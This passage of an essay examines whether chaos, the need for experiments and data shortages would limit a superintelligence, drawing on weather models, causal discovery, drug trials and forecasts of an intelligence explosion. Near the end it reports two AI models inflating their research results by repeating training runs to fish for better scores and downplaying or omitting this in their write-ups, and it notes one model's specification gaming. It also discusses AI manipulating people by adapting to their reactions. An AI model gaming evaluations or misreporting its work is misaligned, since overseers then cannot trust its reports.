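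Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one given everything. They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model. The version with 24-hour time steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2. Shorter steps also give a model's errors more chances to add up, so the toy atmosphere is the better evidence.

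An ideal reasoner could never expect to do worse with more data, because it could average over any details it couldn't determine. Real models can do worse with more data, and they work well partly because they leave things out. An older estimate held that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. As with protein folding, the pessimistic figure applied to one particular method, in this case finding a past day that closely matches today across half the globe. Today's AI models need only about 40 years of records because they learn how weather patterns develop instead of looking for a match.

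The same shortcut makes these models unreliable for estimating how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they still fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. A model that underestimates this growth will make the weather look more predictable than it is.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to make 732 forecasts for 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions to improve the match. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In their longest runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, more than twice the traditional limit.

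Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used knowledge of the future. The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 percent, on day four. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they got a similar improvement by adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting conditions unchanged. The two-week limit is less certain than it once seemed, but no one has yet beaten it with a real forecast of day-to-day weather.

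### Steering instead of predicting

Expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it safely, rather than trying to predict 12 bounces ahead. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. Heninger mentions this as a sign of how much chaos limits a player. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a repost of the AI Impacts essay, draws the opposite lesson. The commenter argues that intelligence is mainly about pushing events toward the outcomes one wants, and that people cope with bad weather by preparing for whatever comes.

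The arithmetic supports the commenter wherever a player can intervene. Each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's course by five. If a player could measure the ball and correct its course to within a tenth of a millimeter after every bounce, the error would never grow beyond about half a millimeter, and the player would need only about 2.3 new bits of information per bounce. To predict 12 bounces, a forecaster needs all 28 bits before the ball is launched, and no instrument can supply many more than that.

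Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. That seems plausible for a plan that depends on exactly what someone will say next week, but unpredictability matters less to a manipulator who can watch how a person reacts and adjust. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI can predict but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting people. Still, an AI that adjusts in this way has to keep taking new measurements and act on them before the errors grow too large to correct.

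## What experiments add, and how far waiting for them slows discovery

Experiments can reveal things that observation alone may never show. Doctors had known for decades that people with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. The drug company Pfizer developed torcetrapib, which raised patients' HDL by about 70 percent, and tested it in a trial of about 15,000 people. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients had died on the drug than without it. Torcetrapib had other harmful effects, but later drugs that raised HDL also did little or nothing for the heart. The many earlier observations were accurate, but they couldn't show whether HDL protects the heart or only tends to be high in people who are healthy for other reasons.

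Pfizer's trial was an intervention because it changed patients' HDL levels instead of only measuring them. Some questions require an intervention because no amount of observation alone can answer them, just as a thermocouple's readings alone may not reveal its type.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, give an example with only two variables. Suppose X and Y both follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and a straight-line relationship connects them. Here are two accounts of why they rise and fall together, with invented numbers:

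- **X causes Y.** X varies around 0 with a variance of 1, and Y equals X plus independent noise with a variance of 1.
- **Y causes X.** Y varies around 0 with a variance of 2, and X equals half of Y plus independent noise with a variance of ½.

Under both accounts, X has a variance of 1, Y has a variance of 2, and their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 1. These numbers and the averages completely describe a pair of Gaussian variables, so any set of observations is equally probable under both accounts. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 even after a million observations, and only the prior can favor one account over the other.

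Now suppose an experimenter sets X to 2. Y will average 2 if X causes Y, but will still average 0 if Y causes X. Y is noisy, so one trial isn't enough to tell which is true, but if X is the cause, each trial supplies about 1.6 bits of evidence on average. Thirteen trials would then supply about 20 bits, whereas the million observations supplied none.

The experimenter can do even better by setting X to 10, a value that a passive observer would almost never see. A single trial then supplies about 36 bits, if the relationship is still linear there. Experiments are powerful partly because the experimenter can choose conditions where the rival theories' predictions differ most.

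There may also be a hidden common cause, as there may be for HDL and healthy hearts. Two experiments can distinguish the three possibilities:

| What is true | Experimenter sets X | Experimenter sets Y |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y changes | X stays the same |
| Y causes X | Y stays the same | X changes |
| Something else causes both | Y stays the same | X stays the same |

Even experiments leave some questions open. Peters and colleagues describe two models that make the same predictions for every observation and every intervention but different predictions about what would have happened in a particular case. If half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and harm an equal number of others. Researchers can't tell which by comparing recovery rates in a trial that gives each patient either the drug or a placebo.

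### Assumptions in place of experiments

The example with X and Y depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that X and the noise are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and that Y is their sum. Someone who believes that Y causes X can still write X as half of Y plus a remainder. When Y is 0, the remainder can be anything from −1 to 1. But when Y is 2, its maximum, X must be 1 and the remainder must be 0. If the remainder were independent noise, its range wouldn't change with Y, so observation alone rules out this account, without an experiment on X or Y.

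*AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that in the wrong direction the leftover part contains both of the original random influences, so it can't be independent of the supposed cause. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that this dependence reveals all the arrows in a linear system of any size if none of its noise is Gaussian. Curved relationships usually reveal the direction too, even with Gaussian noise. Peters and colleagues prove that the exceptions are rare in a mathematical sense, which gives some support to the view that existing data can answer many causal questions.

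However, the method replaces the experiment with assumptions. The noise must be independent of the cause and simply add to its effect, and the basic theorems assume there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops. If those assumptions are false, the reasoner may become very confident in an arrow that doesn't exist. Noise made up of many small influences tends toward a bell curve, and the closer it gets, the more data the reasoner needs to distinguish it from one.

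Natural variation can sometimes provide the evidence an experiment would. People inherit gene variants almost at random, much as researchers assign drugs to patients in a trial. In 2012 geneticists reported that people with a variant that raises HDL had no fewer heart attacks than people without it. A good enough thinker might have predicted the disappointing results of the HDL trials from such data alone, but in 2006 hardly anyone had collected DNA from enough people.

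### How many experiments a good design needs

When there are many variables, good design can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many it takes to find every causal relationship among N variables. If each experiment can set only one variable, the answer is N − 1 in the worst case. If each can set any number of variables, independently and at random, about log2(N) + 1 are enough. For 1,000 variables, this means 10 experiments instead of 999.

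One way is to number the variables from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and run one experiment per digit. In each experiment, the experimenter sets every variable whose number has a 1 in that position and only observes the rest. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment sets one while the experimenter observes the other. Each pair also needs a second test, either with the roles reversed or with neither variable set, and the same ten experiments always include one.

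Ten is the minimum in the worst case, even for a superintelligence, unless it already knows something that rules out some of the possible diagrams. So prior knowledge can replace experiments here too. But the savings shrink if the experimenter can't set many variables at once:

| Variables set at once | Experiments for 1,000 variables |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 10 | About 265 |
| 100 | About 42 |
| 500 | 10 |

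*Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (2017) warns that setting half the variables at once may not be practical in many applications. For example, shutting down 500 of a cell's 1,000 most important genes would probably kill it.

The result also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the sample. Living things are full of feedback, and hidden causes can greatly increase the number of experiments needed. A hidden cause can make two variables move together when the experimenter sets neither, so the test that only observes both becomes unreliable. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) shows that every pair then needs one experiment that sets the first variable but not the second, and another that sets the second but not the first.

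Thirteen well-chosen experiments can still reveal which of 1,000 variables influence which others, directly or indirectly, but not the full diagram of direct causes. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) puts the number needed for that diagram at one per variable, or 1,000 instead of 10. Eberhardt and colleagues had conjectured that about 20 would be enough.

Each "experiment" in these counts also includes as many repeated trials as it takes to determine reliably which variables are correlated. Eberhardt and colleagues call their bounds "combinatorial rather than statistical" and say that statistical issues are critical in practice.

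The experimenter can plan all ten experiments in advance, so with enough laboratories they could all run at the same time, as could the 999 simpler ones. The number of experiments therefore affects the cost more than the delay. Most of the delay comes from experiments that nobody can design until earlier results arrive, which is why Amodei stresses sequences of experiments.

### How much faster thinking would help

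A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how far faster thinking could speed up research. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *S* times as fast, then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/S}$$

Suppose thinking takes two thirds of a project's time and experiments take the rest. If thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, the project goes only about 3 times as fast, because the experiments take as long as before. If better thinking also cuts the time spent on experiments to a tenth, the project goes about 29 times as fast.

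Estimates of how much of a project's time goes to thinking vary widely. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a project in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) assume two thirds in their main example. They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which lasted six years on average. Based on the answers, thinking took 73 percent of the time.

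These figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except laboratory work as thinking, even ethics approval and publication. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, though reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. An AI working on its own wouldn't have to wait for reviewers, but that saving wouldn't come from faster thinking.

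The choice between these figures turns out to matter less than the experiments do. If thinking is 1,000 times as fast, the speed-ups are:

| Share of time spent thinking | Experiments take as long as before | A tenth as long | A hundredth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 67% | 3 | 29 | 250 |
| 73% | 3.7 | 36 | 290 |

Raising the share of research time spent thinking from 5 to 73 percent roughly triples the speed-up, while every tenfold cut in experiment time multiplies it by eight to ten. Once thinking is very fast, the dispute is almost entirely about how many experiments better thinking can make unnecessary and how much it can shorten the rest.

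Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months in the laboratory, 3 of which are biological waiting that nothing can shorten. If AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, the project takes about a year. If robots also do the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months, and waiting makes up 83 percent of that. Nearly all of the eight researchers surveyed thought these speeds too optimistic for designing and running experiments, but the sample was small and they were judging a technology that nobody had yet built.

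*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same law to explain Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in 5 to 10 years, but treats insight as the slow part. If 90 percent of scientific labor is routine work that AI can make almost instant, and the other 10 percent is insights that must come one after another, research can go at most ten times as fast. This is a reasonable picture of AI that is good at routine work, but a poor argument about superintelligence, which by definition would speed up the insights as well.

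### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that experiments can slow down a fast thinker. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times faster, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

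They then argue that research is more flexible than shopping, because thinking can reduce the need for experiments. A good reasoner may realize that old observations already contain the answer, or find a faster test that is just as reliable. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in place of a slow one, or combine many tests and separate the results afterward. It can build a device that does experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs or responds to radio signals. Or it can skip the tests by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

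The theory of experiment design strongly supports the suggestion to combine tests, since doing so can reduce 999 experiments to 10. Quick, unreliable tests can also work well. If each gives the right answer three times out of four, 13 independent tests that agree provide about 20 bits of evidence. But if all the tests are on mice, and mice respond differently from people, the errors aren't independent, and thousands more tests on mice won't show how people respond.

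Building for every possibility is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The test satellite launched in 1977 actually had a correction that engineers could switch on. They ran its clock without the correction for about three weeks, found that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicts, and then switched the correction on. The engineers avoided a delay before launch only by doing the experiment in orbit instead.

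Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget after better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck when they concentrate on it. But reading DNA is easy to divide among machines, and it doesn't require waiting for a slow biological process such as aging. About 8 percent of the genome was still too repetitive for the machines of the time, and researchers didn't finish it until 2022.

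Space probes are another of their examples. Engineers can't repair a probe by trial and error, so they think very carefully and get most things right the first time. This is possible because they know the relevant physics extremely well and can test most parts on the ground. Drug designers have no comparably reliable theory of the human body.

The example of Einstein is weaker than they suggest. They write that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data and that the delay held up no real progress. The theory dates from 1915 and the eclipse test from 1919, so eight years fits only if we count from 1911, when Einstein made a mistaken prediction about the bending of starlight that early expeditions failed to test. They are right, though, that Mercury's orbit strongly supported the final theory before the eclipse.

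They conclude only that the need for data constrains an AI much less than people tend to think. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) takes a similar but more cautious view. He expects a superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and greatly speed up science. But he thinks new bottlenecks will appear, because science depends on many facts that people can learn only by observing, some of them over a long time.

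### How many animal studies thinking can save

Drug regulators have measured how often careful reasoning can replace a slow experiment. Companies often have to test drugs for long-term use on rats for two years to see whether they cause cancer. In the *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024), companies predicted the results of these tests from what they already knew about each drug, and regulators from up to five agencies judged the predictions before seeing the results.

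In 31 of the 45 completed cases, the company thought the rat study would add nothing useful. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of those cases, and all the regulators agreed in 12, or 27 percent of the 45. Skipping only those 12 studies would reduce the number of studies by a factor of about 1.4, and skipping all 31 would reduce it by a factor of about 3. Both reductions are well short of the tenfold cut in the example above, though the judgments came from cautious human experts rather than a superintelligence.

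The company and at least some regulators were confident that a drug would be safe for both rats and people, but in a two-year study it caused uterine cancer in the rats. When the regulators looked back at an earlier six-month study, they found that the drug had markedly increased the weight of the rats' uteruses, which nobody had recognized as a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a better reasoner to notice clues like this, but the experts understood this one only after they had seen the two-year result.

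In another 18 cases, at least some regulators thought the available evidence left the cancer risk unclear, and the rat studies were positive about as often as negative. Nobody knows whether someone better at interpreting that evidence could have predicted the results, or whether it didn't contain enough information to do so.

In December 2025 the FDA, the US drug regulator, proposed letting companies cut six-month toxicity tests on monkeys to three months, or skip them, for some antibody drugs, and use computer models, lab-grown tissue and existing data on human safety instead (Hayes, 2025, *FDA guidance would cut back on using monkeys for safety testing*). A typical program uses more than 100 monkeys at about $50,000 each. The change would apply only to antibodies with a single target. Regulators can relax the rule for these drugs because researchers already have a lot of experience with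 similar ones.

### Waiting in clinical trials

Testing a drug on people takes up most of its development time. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. These figures come from the research institute of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers.

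Some of this time is spent idle between trials. These gaps totaled 17 months in a typical program, according to the IQVIA Institute's 2025 report, and have since grown by 3 months, according to its *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Even eliminating all 20 months would shorten the ten years only to a little over eight. Regulators are no longer the main cause of delay. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026).

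AI might save more time by choosing better drugs. OpenAI reports that only 7.9 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval, so companies start about 13 programs for each success. Early results suggest that AI can improve these odds. IQVIA (2026) found that 75 percent of recent AI-enabled programs at smaller, newer companies passed Phase I, the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. If the overall success rate doubled, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs. But each drug would still take just as long to test, so the first cure wouldn't arrive sooner.

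Amodei has suggested in an interview that trials of better drugs might take only a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and nearly 84 percent of the final trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent for all diseases. But these trials still typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them.

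A much more effective drug could shorten the trial, as Amodei argues, although Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't make bones break sooner. Suppose 2 percent of untreated patients break a bone each year, and a perfect drug prevents every fracture. If 500 people take the drug and 500 take a placebo, there will be about ten fractures after a year, all in the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, the chance of all ten occurring in the placebo group would be about 1 in 1,000, so the trial supplies about ten bits of evidence. A one-year trial could therefore show that such a drug works, but not whether it is still safe after five years.

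Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo says that getting bone density qualified as a substitute for fractures in trials took 12 years, mainly because the existing data were scattered among companies and the approval process was slow. A superintelligence with access to those data might have done the analysis in an afternoon.

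Such shortcuts matter most for aging, Kelly's main example, because the outcome that counts is how long people live. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that works on aging, as saying that nobody can scale up measurements of even a monkey's lifespan. However, researchers already have frozen blood from people they have followed for decades, so some of the waiting is over. An AI could search those samples for a marker that predicts a long life, then test drugs by whether they improve it. HDL was a similar marker, and had predicted healthy hearts in decades-long studies. Someone would still have to raise the new marker in living people and see whether they live longer.

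## Whether AI research itself would run short of data

Experiments on new ways of training neural networks run on computers, and many finish within hours, while experiments in biology and medicine can involve waiting for cells to grow or bones to break. Forecasts of very rapid change therefore often start with AI research instead of biology. In these forecasts, AI systems learn to do all the work of AI researchers and then design better successors, which design better ones still. People call this a software intelligence explosion because it doesn't depend on new hardware. The resulting superintelligence would then work on medicine, engineering and everything else.

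A shortage of data could still slow this down. Today's language models learn from trillions of words, far more than anyone could read, and then practice on tasks that people have built for them. So a more practical version of the webcam question is whether these systems could improve themselves quickly, and then master other work, without large amounts of new data from the real world.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

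In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, expects an isolated AI that improves itself against tests to get better at the tests and not much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Reed observes that models become good at what they practice. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. According to Mechanize, a company that builds them, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure in a leading model. Reed thinks AI companies wouldn't work this way if skills carried over easily from one task to another.

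He argues that there is nothing to practice on for most skills. Programming is an exception because people post their finished code online, but for most other work the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B," meaning no public archive of how founders negotiate a round of investment.

The usual answer is that AI could become much more sample-efficient. Reed doubts that it has improved much at this so far, and points out that even an enormous improvement is useless without relevant data. He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI needs access to the real task to tell whether a simulated one teaches the real skill. Automatic scoring can mislead even in programming. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the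 AI-written fixes that pass a popular benchmark's tests.

Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up what customers will pay for a new product, because they haven't decided yet. Reed takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

He is right that no learner can learn from nothing, but relevant data are rarely completely absent. Someone who reads ten chess books and then plays 50 games will probably beat someone who only plays the 50 games, so descriptions help a learner who can combine them with a little practice. Human entrepreneurs don't know what customers want either, and they find out by trying a few things. Hayek's argument shows that an AI would have to try things too, but not that it would need millions of attempts.

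In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed extends the argument to AI research itself. Researchers have to choose promising experiments, coordinate many projects and run huge computing clusters, and much of what they know isn't recorded anywhere. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. In this scenario, gathering the first useful recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and delays like these could add several years. But this example is about making chips, which a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need to do at first.

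Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for several leading AI developers. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page, and only a few people know enough about such attacks to design the tasks. McIntyre told Transformer that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop."

### Forethought's reply

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research group Forethought considers the possible data shortages one at a time. It concludes that they would slow an intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

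Examples of each job could run short, because current methods might need millions of them, which could take decades to collect. Forethought expects AI researchers in a data center to solve this by inventing a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. The data would then be easy to gather. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience.

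Another possible bottleneck is the quantity of training data, which has grown exponentially and can't keep doing so. Forethought replies that forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same abilities from less computation and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Companies have improved their data by filtering the web and paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods rely on skills that people already have, so improving data this way gets harder once AI is better than the best people. The AI would then have to make its own examples, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the result. Forethought thinks this will work, partly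 because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

Forethought calls a final problem the "paradigm tax." The first AI to match human researchers will have learned from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If it invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the new design, and it may understand its own invention less well than it understood the Transformer. This is a weakness of using human records as a prior, since they help most with ideas people have already had. The AI could write its own material, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people.

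Forethought argues that the last two handicaps are about the same size at every stage, so progress still speeds up. Some invented numbers show how this works, and what would make it fail:

| Generation of AI | Time with no data shortage | Every generation takes 50% longer | The handicap grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
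| Third | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |

A handicap removes the acceleration only if it grows fast enough, since a constant one just delays everything. Forethought has a good reason to expect the paradigm tax to shrink, because an AI that learns from less data will also need a smaller library for each new idea. It is harder to be sure about data quality, because good examples could take steadily more effort to produce if answers become harder to check as the problems become harder.

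Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. It guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year. But it concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the start of the explosion, when AI can first do AI research, especially if reinforcement learning keeps producing narrow skills.

Forethought also concedes that some improvements help only in very large training runs. An improvement might save 10 percent in a small run but make a large one four times as efficient. If so, part of past software progress depended on growing computing power and would slow without that growth. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, though it counts the problem as a shortage of computation. Its researcher Tom Davidson has since become less worried. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms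 cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he judges the effect small, but this depends on his guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the relevant data.

### Where past progress came from

Forethought's reply about quantity depends on the assumption that software can keep improving without more data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where earlier gains came from. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Han and Patel, who is a podcaster, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text.

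Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44, and data accounts for roughly two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. This supports Reed's suspicion that the algorithms themselves have improved modestly.

However, the largest of these training runs used perhaps a millionth of the computation that leading models need. Patel and Han think careful selection matters less for big models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also say that model research mostly made larger training runs possible, a benefit their comparison doesn't measure.

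Much of the improvement came from choosing better pages from the web, so better data doesn't have to be newly collected. Patel and Han mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do this kind of work by training models on different selections and comparing the results. But selecting from a fixed collection can't keep improving the data forever, and Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-written text can extend the collection.

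### How far computation can replace data

Each year, the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues therefore asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation and a fixed amount of text. They used 200 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

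Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first, as does using a bigger model. Eventually the model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues delayed this by penalizing large internal values up to 30 times as strongly as usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which loosely resembles the ideal reasoner's weighted mixture of hypotheses.

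Extrapolation suggests that with unlimited computation, the full method would need only about a fifth as much data as the standard one. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaging models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens worked better than ordinary training on 73 billion. So computation can replace a good deal of data, even with fairly simple methods.

A fivefold saving in data would match about 55 years of growth in the web at 3 percent a year, but less than two and a half years of growth in a developer's demand for data if computation keeps growing fourfold each year. The usual rule for efficient training calls for twice the data when computation quadruples.

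Training repeatedly on the same text also takes time. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on a fixed set of a billion tokens. After careful tuning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, did best after 32 passes through the text, and one about a tenth as large did best after 240. Training worked best when the model was adjusted after each relatively small batch of text. These adjustments have to happen one after another, so extra chips speed up training only to a limited extent. By Min's extrapolation, a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result, so a developer who needed the model sooner would have to accept a worse result.

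*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but that the benefit of further repetition falls quickly. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated text can even make training less efficient in small models.

People still learn from far less. A ten-year-old may have heard 100 million words, about a hundred-thousandth of 10 trillion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because models learn about far more subjects than a child, who also learns by seeing and touching. But a fivefold saving is small next to a hundred-thousandfold gap, so Forethought's argument depends on AI inventing much better methods than these.

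### Asking AI to invent a training method

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI can invent such methods (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, try to improve the training a language model gets after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

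On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and after Epoch adjusted for this the figure was 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their best score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

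The models could train a system and measure its performance as often as their budget allowed, so a lack of real-world data doesn't explain this result. They had the kind of feedback that Reed says is missing elsewhere. Newer models that had probably been trained on descriptions of the human method did better, which fits Forethought's idea of a paradigm tax, though they may simply have been more capable. Even these models couldn't match the original, so part of the problem was carrying out the idea. The test covered only one invention, and models are improving quickly.

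Results from the AI company Prime Intellect support the same conclusion. Its agents also had no internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method, although the stronger models chose and ran experiments much better than the weaker ones.

AI does much better when the goal is a number that it can check within minutes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a speed record for training a small image classifier on one chip, though as the title indicates, the model also exploited loopholes. AI can handle larger engineering jobs too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage of a model's training, from a fairly vague request.

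### A sudden fall in prediction error

Other evidence suggests that AI research is speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor and regards progress at it as key to understanding progress in AI. The same link between prediction and compression underlies Solomonoff induction.

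In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the effective number of candidate words at each step used to shrink by about 2 percent a year and now shrinks by about 14 percent.

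Loss also falls when a developer uses more text or a bigger model, so the acceleration doesn't show that models are learning more from each piece of data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the acceleration happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a delayed increase in scale at almost the same time. The earlier figures fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He still thinks the figures make continued acceleration more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the test text is a small sample.

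The source of that text matters most for the argument about data. OpenAI used its own code, and code is the one subject for which Reed agrees that AI has plenty of examples. A model could get much better at predicting code without learning anything about negotiating with investors.

Loss also misses progress from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which adds Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Models can therefore improve a great deal without better pretraining, as long as someone supplies tasks that can be scored reliably.

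### Would better learning carry over?

Suppose AI researchers invent a far more efficient way to learn, using code, mathematics and simulations. Reed and Forethought disagree about whether it would work equally well where feedback is slow or missing.

Forethought expects it would, because learning algorithms carry over to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. The Transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robots. Similarly, people can do string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savanna.

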